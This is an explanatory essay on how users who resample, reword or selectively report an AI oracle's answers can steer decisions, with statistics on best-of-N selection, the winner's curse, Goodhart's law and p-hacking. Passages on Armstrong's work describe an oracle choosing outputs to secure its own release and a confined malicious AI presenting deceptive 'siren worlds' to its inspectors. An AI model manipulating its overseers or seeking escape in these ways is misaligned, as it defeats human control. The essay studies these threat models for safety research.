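# Selection effects when people question an AI oracle repeatedly and keep the answers they like

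## What an oracle is and how its users can select among answers

In research on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to the questions people put to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. Researchers have discussed oracles mainly as a way to use the knowledge of a very capable system without letting it act, and they have worried mostly about what an oracle might do to the people who consult it. But those people can also ask again, reword the question or try another model, and pass on only the answers they like. They can then use even an honest oracle's answers to justify a decision that the full set of answers would not support.

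### Why people have proposed oracles

The case for oracles starts from a worry about AI systems that act. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence will stop at the human level, and feared that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to flawed goals. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, but an oracle avoids part of it because a system that cannot act has fewer ways to do damage with a bad goal. Armstrong and his coauthors still found considerable challenges in controlling even an oracle.

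Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use a simple model of the problem in which an oracle answers a human's question by picking one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode. At least one eventually leads to the oracle's release through its effect on whoever reads it. Release carries the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward picks that output. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe against an arbitrarily clever oracle should also be safe against a less clever one. Stronger containment does not help here, because the answer still has to reach the reader.

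A more recent proposal is meant to remove the motive. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors describe a design they call the Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and LawZero is now building the system. The design divides agency into three parts: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose pursuing intelligence while limiting the other two. Their model is an idealised scientist who predicts what will happen but has no preference among the outcomes.

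Between them, these proposals and the wider discussion of oracles yield five safety claims, which later sections test against a user who selects:

1. An oracle only answers, so it can change the world only through what people do with its answers.
2. An oracle can want nothing: a disinterested predictor, whose designers train it to have no stake in what its predictions bring about, has no reason to slant them.
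3. Designers can make an oracle's answers independent of being read, as in the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.
4. Designers can keep an oracle's answers short, as in the low-bandwidth oracle, which may answer only from a short list of permitted answers.
5. A human decides what to do with the answer, and can check it by asking again.

The first four concern the oracle. Only the fifth mentions the person asking, and it assumes that this person wants to know the truth.

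### The official and the hospital

In the mailing-list message *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom wrote that a wise asker could ask questions that make later steps safer, while an unwise one might ask dangerous questions. He added that the unwise asker would presumably otherwise build an unsafe AI directly. The example used in the following sections involves no dangerous question. An official who wants to close a hospital asks an oracle whether closure is safe. Closure is unsafe, and the oracle usually answers correctly, but in 10% of samples (fresh answers to the same question) it answers that closure is safe.

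The oracle produces the answers. The user, here the official, chooses what to ask and which answers to keep. The audience, perhaps a council that has to approve the closure, sees only what the user shows it. The user and the audience can be the same person, as when someone keeps asking until the answer is reassuring and then believes it.

LawZero's researchers take users into account. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that their training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but they exclude deliberate harmful use of an honest predictor from the argument's scope. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that the system could be misused and conclude that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. This is a reasonable way to divide a hard problem, but it leaves open how much protection remains when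 the person choosing the questions has a stake in the answers.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by building a system that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carries out the answer. A reader commenting on a forum summary of it argued that the paper draws the line between agents and non-agents too sharply, since a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". The official does something milder than either, with no automated loop and no stream of actions. But the official supplies the part of agency that the designers left out, a preference among outcomes, and applies it to the answers after the oracle has given them.

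### Why the same question gets different answers

Selection matters mostly when an oracle's replies to the same question vary, as those of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, generally do. A language model writes step by step, assigning a probability to every candidate for the next word or piece of a word based on the text so far. At each step, a program draws one candidate at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. One different draw early on can therefore change the rest of the answer.

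A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely candidates. The model gives each candidate a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so a candidate with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose the official's oracle answers in a single word, and at T = 1 the word is "safe" with probability 10% and "unsafe" with probability 90%. At T = 0.5 the chance of "safe" drops to about 1.2%, and at T = 2 it rises to 25%. As T approaches zero, the program takes the top candidate, so the official gets "unsafe" every time. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so the answer depends on many draws, and the 10% then stands for the share of whole runs that end in "safe". Potash (2026) notes in *Latent Coherence* that most reasoning models offer no control over temperature, so users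 often cannot reduce the variation.

The wording and context of a question change the probability of each answer. A language model has learned from text by many different people, and the text it is given tends to make it write like a particular kind of writer, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls a "persona". A question that opens with a page on wasteful hospital spending gives the model a different document to continue than one that opens with ambulance times.

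Much smaller changes in wording can matter too. Potash tested seven frontier models on problems with known probabilities, and worded a subset of the questions in three nearly identical ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each model gave a probability directly and, in separate calls, gave the component probabilities from which the same figure can be calculated. The gap between the direct and calculated figures shifted with the wording, with a standard deviation that ranged from 0.16 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5. When the probability is near 50%, that range is equivalent to about 4 to 16 percentage points.

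These numbers measure a gap computed from several answers, not how far any one answer moved. Potash asked each wording only once, so the numbers also mix the effect of wording with ordinary sampling variation. For six of the seven models, the variation was larger when the evidence was given in words like "usually" than when it was given in figures. Questions about closing a hospital tend to give evidence in words.

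Some of an oracle's error is scatter, which changes with the wording of the question, and some is constant. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap in Potash's test, but GLM's gap mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's stayed the same. Averaging several answers would reduce the scatter but do little about the constant error. Scatter is useful to a user who selects because it gives them a range of answers to choose from.

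An oracle can return a probability instead of sampling an answer. The Scientist AI's inference machine takes a question and a proposed answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Given the official's question about the hospital and the answer "closure is safe", it might return 0.1. It should return 0.1 again if asked again, because the 2025 design requires that identical queries give the same result and that no memory passes between them. An oracle that sampled its answer in proportion to the same probability would answer "safe" one time in ten, so the official would have a reason to keep asking that oracle but not the inference machine.

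This stability is less certain in a working system, because the trained network only approximates the one correct probability. Bengio and colleagues also let the predictor estimate the probability by averaging over a small set of sampled explanatory statements. Unless the designers fix the random draws, this average will vary slightly between calls. More importantly, the guarantee covers only identical queries. "Is closure safe?" and "Is closure safe if ambulance times hold steady?" are two queries, each with its own correct probability, and the official may prefer the answer to the second. The Scientist AI also has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, since the neutral estimator evaluates them. If users can see those arguments, they can pick among them even when the probability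 does not change.

### Three forms of selection, and their relative in statistics

The official can exploit this in three ways. Resampling means asking the same system the same question again to get a new answer. Prompt shopping means changing the wording, settings or model until a preferred answer appears. Selective reporting means showing others some of the answers and withholding the rest. The first two produce a set of answers and the third determines which of them the audience sees, so in practice they are used together. If the official asked thirty times and gave the council all thirty answers, nobody would be misled.

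Scientists face a closely related problem, and its terms are useful here. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it ten times and gets nine heads. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences, about 1.1% of the time. This figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect (here, if the coin is fair). It is often misread as the probability that the coin is fair. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. A fair coin will sometimes give a significant result, and a result that indicates an effect where none exists is called a false positive. When there is no real effect, the 5% threshold limits the chance of a false positive to at most one in twenty, provided that the researcher chooses one test beforehand and reports it whatever the outcome.

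p-hacking breaks that condition. It means trying several analyses of data and reporting the one that reaches statistical significance. A researcher studying hospital closures might count deaths within 30 days, then within 90, then leave out patients over 80, then drop a region with odd records. Each choice may be defensible. But each gives chance another opening, and a reader who sees a single p-value will take it for the result of a single test.

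The official's mistaken "safe" answer is a false positive in the same sense, with a rate of 10% instead of the 5% that scientists conventionally accept. The council is in the position of the journal's reader, except that the reader knows what error rate the test was meant to have, while nobody has told the council how often this oracle answers "safe" about hospitals that are not safe to close. The official can also try again much faster, since a new answer from a language model often takes seconds, while a new analysis can take a researcher an afternoon.

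## How choosing among answers steers outcomes

The claim that the official can steer what happens by choosing among answers, although the oracle has no preference about hospitals, rests on three premises:

1. The oracle's answers to the question vary.
2. The user keeps an answer by a test that tracks what the user likes.
3. Somebody acts on the answer the user keeps.

If all three are true, outcomes shift towards what the user likes. In practice each is true to a degree, and the size of the shift depends on how true each one is.

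### Testing the premises

On some questions, answers vary less than the hospital example suggests. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) compares ten replies to each question from a company's document-search assistant. The replies scored 0.90 on average for shared meaning and 0.49 for shared wording, so the assistant usually gave the same answer in different words. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tests models on exam questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, and reports that overall accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 percentage points. A model can be this consistent and still be systematically wrong.

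Both results are compatible with the official getting a different answer by asking again. Overall accuracy can stay level while individual answers flip in both directions, and a measure of shared meaning may barely distinguish "closure is safe" from "closure is unsafe". Answers to open questions also seem to vary more than answers to factual ones. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), the model DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about a paper eight times. Similarity between runs averaged 0.66 overall and 0.75 on questions about the paper's data and sources, while answers about causes and reasons varied more. The official's question, whether a town can safely lose its hospital, is also about causes. Switching off deliberate randomness may not remove this variation, since *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which outputs varied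 even under hosted settings that should have been deterministic.

How much choosing among answers steers the outcome depends on how closely the user's score for an answer correlates with that answer's effect on the outcome. The official can see the word "safe" and keep that answer, but the answer is only a means to closing the hospital. If the official keeps the most confident reply and the council trusts cautious ones, the selection doesn't help close the hospital.

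The size of that effect depends on the audience. Suppose the council approves closure 20% of the time after an "unsafe" answer and 70% of the time after a "safe" one, and does not suspect that anyone asked more than once. Each query returns "safe" 10% of the time, so a single query gives a 25% chance of closure. If the official asks up to ten times and shows the council a "safe" answer if one appears, the chance is 53%, and with up to 44 queries it is about 70%. An opponent of closure who asks up to twice, hoping for "unsafe", lowers the chance to 20.5%. The oracle has the same answer distribution in every case, so the whole difference between 20.5% and 70% comes from who is asking.

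If the council ignored oracles, asking again would not affect the outcome, though the official might still use the answer as a pretext for a decision already made. Selection therefore has the most effect where people trust the oracle. Making an oracle more trustworthy on single queries also makes a selected answer more persuasive.

### The chance of getting the wanted answer

If each query independently has a 10% chance of returning "safe", the chance that none of N queries returns it is 0.9^N, so the chance of at least one "safe" is 1 − 0.9^N. This chance first exceeds one half at 7 queries and reaches 65% at 10, 88% at 20 and 99% at 44.

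The calculation assumes that a new query is a fresh chance of error, which is not true of constant errors, such as a misreading of the evidence about one particular hospital. Take a large number of hospitals, all unsafe to close, and an oracle that answers "safe" in 10% of samples on average. That average is compatible with very different patterns:

| Queries | Every hospital: 10% "safe" | Half the hospitals: 20%, the rest: 0% | One hospital in ten: 100%, the rest: 0% |
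|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| 44 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

In the last column, asking again helps neither the official nor an honest user who repeats the question to catch a mistake. In general, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where p is the chance of success on one try and E is the average over questions (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026, *More Bang for the Buck*). The paper studies correct solutions to coding and mathematics problems, but the same formula applies to any answer the asker wants. On many coding and mathematics tasks, the chance of no success after k tries falls roughly as k^(−α), commonly with α below 1. If α is 0.5, halving that chance takes four times as many tries, whereas in the independent hospital example it takes about seven more tries.

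An official who switches to another model may not get an independent answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. When averaged, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

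Shared errors thus limit what a selective user can get by asking several models. They also make a second opinion from another model a weaker defence. If several models wrongly answer that this hospital is safe to close, the official gets the wanted answer at once, and a council that consults another model will probably get the same answer.

### How far the best of N moves the answers

Most answers are longer than one word and can be more or less persuasive. To get a persuasive two-page reply about the hospital, the official can use best-of-N selection, which means collecting N answers and keeping the one that scores highest on some test. Suppose this score, called "appeal" here, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average appeal of the best answer is then 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. *Calculating The Gaussian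 Expected Maximum* compares ways of computing these values and gives a simple upper bound, √(2 ln N), that shows how slowly they grow. Going from 10 queries to 100 adds 0.97, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73 and takes ten times as many extra queries.

Correlation also shrinks the gain here. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each score is the sum of a part that all the answers share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which answer scores highest, so the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.77, the best of ten averages 0.74 instead of 1.54.

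A second measure of selection is how much it changes the distribution of answers, usually expressed as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, we divide each answer's probability after selection by its probability before, then average the natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers that selection produces. A divergence of zero means that selection has not changed the distribution.

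For best-of-N selection the divergence is easy to derive. Let u be the share of the oracle's possible answers that a given answer beats on appeal. For a fresh answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N answers has u below some value x only if all N do, which happens with probability x^N. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an answer at u by N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of this factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/N over the selected answers, which gives a divergence of

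ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Researchers long quoted it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, though close to exact when the system is unlikely to give the same answer twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of systems, including those with continuous outputs.

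The bound can be far too high for short answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a system that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. However many samples a user takes to get a 1, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, because selection can at most double the probability of that answer. In the yes-or-no hospital example, choosing the best of ten answers gives a divergence of 0.89, while the bound is 1.40. The divergence in that example can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, with any number of samples.

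AI developers value a small divergence because it implies that the selected system has kept most of the original's capabilities. It offers the council no such reassurance, since a divergence of 0.89 is enough to raise the chance of a false answer from 10% to 65%. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N answers beats a single fresh answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 91% for N = 10, because the fresh answer is as likely as any of the other N to be the best of the whole set.

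### Stopping at the first acceptable answer

The official may use a first-acceptable rule, asking until an answer passes a fixed test and then stopping, rather than collect a hundred replies and rank them. If a fraction a of the oracle's answers pass, the official needs 1/a queries on average. The rule removes the answers that fail and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions, so each passing answer becomes 1/a times as likely as before. The divergence of the selected distribution from the original is therefore exactly ln(1/a).

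For "any answer that says closure is safe", a is 0.1 and the divergence is 2.30, the same ceiling that best-of-N approaches on a yes-or-no question. When answers vary by degree, though, a best-of-N user who asks more times gets more extreme answers, without limit. If the user instead keeps the first acceptable answer, being willing to ask more times makes them more likely to get one but doesn't change what kind of answer it is. The selection pressure then rises only if the user makes the test stricter.

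Stopping at the first acceptable answer protects against extremes only if the test for acceptance is lenient. A user who accepts only the top 1% of answers needs 100 queries on average and gets a mean appeal of 2.67, slightly more than the 2.51 from choosing the best of 100 answers. The divergence is also higher, at 4.61 compared with 3.62.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a lenient test to AI systems themselves. It starts from the hypothesis that once a reply scores above some threshold for harmlessness, a higher score matters little to people. It suggests a threshold of −12 on a scale from −36 to 0, so a system could choose among the replies that meet it by some other criterion.

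The rule also resembles optional stopping in statistics, where a researcher decides whether to collect more data after seeing the results so far.

### The winner's curse

The official might sincerely want the best advice and treat appeal as a sign of quality. Suppose that an answer's appeal is its quality plus noise, and that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so appeal has a standard deviation of √2. The most appealing of 100 answers is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so its average appeal is √2 × 2.51 = 3.55.

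The chosen answer is, on average, much worse than it looks. Its apparent quality is the sum of its true quality and noise, and because the two have the same distribution, each supplies half of any given total on average. An answer that looks 3.55 units good is therefore on average 1.77 units good. This is the winner's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be worse than it looks, because selection favours errors that make an option look better. If the variances differ, quality's average share of the total is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. For example, if noise has three times the standard deviation of quality, the best of 100 answers looks 7.9 units good but is on average 0.8 units good.

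The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions and tenders. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in decision analysis in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. They considered three options with equal true value and unbiased estimates that each had a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

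The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, found an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, although the highest estimate identifies the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

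The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out that someone who suffers the curse may still have made the best available decision, and that the mistake lies in expecting too much from it. The official in the example above gains 1.77 units of quality by asking a hundred times and goes wrong only by expecting 3.55.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. This lowers the noisiest estimates the most. One reader of the LessWrong post tried it on ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate and a margin of error. One box was labelled 50, give or take one. The other nine had margins of up to 20 and labels as high as 60, but each held 45 coins. The correction changed the choice because some labels were noisier than others. If all ten had been equally noisy, the highest label would still have been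 the best bet. Other readers objected that the method leaves the source of the prior unspecified. An official who has seen only an oracle's most appealing answers would have trouble forming a prior.

Everything so far assumes that appealing answers tend to be good ones. If appeal and quality are normally distributed with correlation r, the most appealing of N answers has an average quality of r times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, measured in standard deviations of quality above the mean. Equal variances give a correlation of 0.71, which produces the 1.77 above. With a correlation of zero, a hundred queries are no better than one, and at −0.3 the most appealing of 100 answers is on average 0.75 standard deviations worse than a random answer. The official who keeps asking until the oracle says "safe" is in an even worse position, because closure is unsafe and every answer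 that passes the test is therefore false.

### Goodhart's law

The winner's curse belongs to a family of problems that people discuss under the name of Goodhart's law, often in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting on the measure also selects noise. This is the winner's curse, and no imperfect measure avoids it.
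- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but selection reaches extreme cases where the relationship is different.
- Causal: somebody acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who changes grades without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: a person with other goals exploits the fact that somebody relies on the measure.

An official who honestly looks for the best answer faces the regressional problem in this family. The council faces a different one, because it treats an oracle's verdict as a measure of safety, and an official who selects verdicts to win its vote is an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. A prior that corrects for ordinary noise will not be enough for the council, because the official can choose how much noise to select.

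How much harm hard selection does depends on the distribution of errors in the score. The forum post *when is goodhart catastrophic* models a score as true value plus an independent error and examines how average value changes as the required score rises. If extreme errors are very rare, as under the normal distribution, average value keeps rising. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are less rare, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Average value then rises at first but falls back to its level without selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) published a formal version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

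A reader objected to the word "catastrophic", pointing out that ending up no better than average is where everyone started. The post's authors replied that independence between error and value guarantees outcomes won't fall below average, and that a worse result requires the two to depend on each other. Dependence can also limit the gains from selection. Suppose the error is large for options of middling value and zero for all others. Very high scores then belong almost only to middling options with lucky errors, and value never gets far above average however hard anyone selects. Other commenters thought independence implausible for the cases that matter most in AI, such as a proposal written cleverly enough to manipulate its judge.

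### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, a coauthor of *Thinking inside the box*, developed an extreme version of the problem. In his thought experiment, people have confined a malicious superintelligent AI so that it can only act like an oracle. It designs possible future worlds, people inspect them, and any world they approve comes about. The AI answers questions about each design honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present. It would present a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible features at a level of detail no inspector reaches.

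Armstrong then argues that the problem remains without the AI, because siren worlds exist among all the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them. A wide enough search for the world that scores best on inspection will find them. It will also find what he calls marketing worlds, in which everything serves to score well on inspection. A marketing world hides no deliberate evil, but it may be terrible in every other respect. A truly good world is unlikely to score as high because its inhabitants put their effort into living well rather than impressing an observer. Adding more checks does not solve the problem, since the top candidate will then be whichever world best passes the longer list.

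Armstrong's solution is to search less hard. One option is satisficing, which means setting a standard for an acceptable world and picking at random among the worlds that meet it. Siren and marketing worlds are rare and get chosen only because they rank highest, so a random pick will probably miss them. Another option is to limit the number of candidates. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future produce about 33 million possible worlds. Armstrong thinks this is too few to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions itself introduces a system that optimises for passing inspection.

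Commenters objected that a high score doesn't necessarily mean low value. One argued that a proxy and the true goal may well peak in different places, but that we can't infer from this how good the proxy's peak is by the standard of the goal. If score and value were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top-scoring world would be as good on average as one picked at random. The top-scoring world should still have the highest expected value if the score was the inspectors' best estimate of value.

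One of Armstrong's two replies was that score and value compete for the same resources. For example, if people want apples and the test counts bananas, the world with the most bananas probably contains no apples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later formalised a similar argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model has limited resources and a proxy that omits some things people value, and they derive the conditions under which optimising the proxy indefinitely makes overall value arbitrarily low. A commenter on *when is goodhart catastrophic* found the result unsurprising, because the model assumes that getting more of one good thing always means getting less of others.

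The other reply concerned how many candidates people search. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^102 random worlds will almost certainly include acceptable ones, and the chance that it includes a siren is about 10^−18. A search through 10^121 worlds will probably include about ten sirens, and one of them will rank highest. A commenter suggested taking the first world that passes, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own proposal. Under that rule, the chance that the chosen world is a siren stays at about 10^−20 however long the search takes.

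If appeal and quality are independent at the extremes, the commenters are right that hard selection does no worse on average than random choice, but if the two compete for resources, Armstrong is right. For an official with a chatbot, the odds matter more than either argument. A thousand samples can be expected to include answers that are about one in a thousand, but resampling will not produce an answer that is one in 10^20. The official is therefore much more likely to end up with an ordinary mistake than with a siren. These odds don't apply to a system that somebody has trained to produce winning answers, because training can make rare answers common.

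### When selection helps

Selection improves results if the test reliably favors correct answers. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. If an AI system finds a valid proof in 10% of attempts, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one valid proof, and the checker rejects the failed attempts. The formula is the same as for the hospital, but here the selected answer is correct. Meir and colleagues note that relatively small models can match or exceed the single-attempt performance of larger ones when they have many attempts and a program that checks the results.

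They also asked how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. They proved that the best policy is to try each problem once, drop the solved ones and repeat with the rest, because a failed attempt suggests that a problem is hard. This policy keeps its advantage even if the checker makes mistakes, as long as the checker's rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting answers add up to less than one.

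Mistakes in the checker matter more for how far a user can trust an answer that passes. Suppose that 10% of an oracle's answers are correct, and that the checker passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the user keeps the first answer that passes, it will be correct 69% of the time. If only 1% of the oracle's answers are correct, this falls to 17%. Asking more times raises the chance that some answer passes, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct. When questions differ in difficulty, an answer that passes only after fifty failures deserves less trust than one that passes at once, because the failures are evidence that the oracle rarely answers that question correctly.

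With best-of-N selection and an imperfect score, more queries can do harm. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. In a small sample, the group with the higher average score tends to win. In a large sample the winner comes from far out in the tail, so the group with the wider spread has the advantage. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls. With normally distributed scores, the top wrong answer catches up at roughly

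N = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)),

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages are 1 apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, this happens after about 7 samples; if they differ by 0.25, it takes about 3,000.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers for each. The problems came from mathematics and programming, so the correct answers were known, and the scores came from reward models, AI systems trained to rate answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, while wrong answers often had more variable ones. With a perfect test, the failure rate falls exponentially as samples increase, but with reward models, accuracy often rose more slowly, levelled off or declined. Their remedy uses only the scores to estimate the groups of correct and wrong answers, and stops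 sampling near the point where accuracy is predicted to start falling. This improved accuracy in the cases where more sampling would have reduced it.

The study of Colombian law illustrates how much a good test of answers can help. The best of its 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 only 84.3%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A user who could recognise the correct answer would get nearly 98.4% right by asking every model. Voting could not achieve this because the models tend to be wrong together.

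No program can check whether closing a hospital is safe, but the council could check parts of the official's case, for instance by recalculating ambulance times from a map or looking up a study the oracle cited. For those parts, it doesn't matter how many times the official asked, because a travel time the council works out itself is equally reliable however many answers the official discarded.

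## Asking the same question until the answer suits

Resampling, or asking again, is the official's easiest way to get a different answer. Whether it misleads anyone depends on what the official does with the earlier answers.

Unlike a selective user, who discards unwelcome answers, a researcher who practises optional stopping keeps all the data. For example, after testing 20 patients without a significant result, the researcher adds 10 more, analyses all 30 together and stops if the result is now significant. In an honest replication, the researcher decides beforehand how many times to repeat the study and counts every result.

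The table gives the chance of getting a case for closure within ten queries under each rule the official could follow, if the answers are independent. Under optional stopping, the official shows the council every answer so far and stops as soon as "safe" answers outnumber "unsafe" ones. Under honest replication, the official asks ten times and needs at least six "safe" answers.

| Rule | Oracle answers "safe" 10% of the time | 30% | 45% |
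|---|---|---|---|
| Show one "safe" answer, discard the rest | 65% | 97% | over 99% |
| Optional stopping | 11% | 41% | 67% |
| Honest replication | under 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

In the first column, keeping the "unsafe" answers removes nearly all the advantage of asking again, because it takes two "safe" answers to outweigh one "unsafe" answer that stays on the record. Even with unlimited queries, optional stopping succeeds with probability p/(1 − p), where p, the chance of "safe" on one query, is below one half. That probability is 11% in the first column and 82% in the last, so optional stopping works best when the evidence is nearly balanced. This is the case for a scientist testing for an effect that doesn't exist, since the data favor neither conclusion.

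### What flexibility does to the false-positive rate

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect to measure how often a researcher would still report one. The basic experiment compared two groups of 20 people. The simulated researcher had one or more common freedoms in collecting and analysing the data, and reported a finding if any permitted analysis was significant at the 5% level. Each false-positive rate comes from 15,000 simulated samples.

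| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Measure two related outcomes and test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
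| All four | 60.7% |

No single freedom does much more than double the nominal false-positive rate, but combining them multiplies the researcher's options. Using all four is equivalent to making about 18 independent attempts at a 5% test. A stricter threshold helps, but at the 1% level the four freedoms together still produce false positives 21.5% of the time.

Simmons and his coauthors examined optional stopping because colleagues had told them that it hardly mattered. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each further person per group and gives up at 50 gets a false positive 22.1% of the time. Testing after every 20 additions per group lowers this to 12.7%, and starting with 20 people per group while testing after every addition gives 16.3%. The 22.1% comes from up to 41 tests, which would have produced a rate of 88% if each had used entirely new data.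 The actual rate is lower because successive tests share most of their data and so tend to agree. A user who resamples an oracle and discards the failures is closer to the case where every test uses new data.

They also ran a real experiment, in which students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard another song (p = 0.04). The short write-up reported 20 students, two songs and a statistical adjustment for the age of each student's father. The full one added that there were 34 students, a third song and about a dozen other questions, and that the results were checked after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33. Every statement in the short write-up was true, just as the official would be telling the truth when showing the council one genuine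 answer.

### How common p-hacking is

The simulations show the effects flexibility can have but don't measure how often researchers use it. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted they had looked at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data. That is the share of scientists who have done this, not the share of studies affected.

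Most of these people may not have meant to deceive anyone. In about 30 psychology articles, Simmons and his coauthors found that researchers had used different rules to discard reaction times as "too fast", from dropping the fastest 2.5% to dropping anything under 300 milliseconds. Each of these rules is defensible, so a researcher who hopes for a particular result can sincerely choose the one that produces it.

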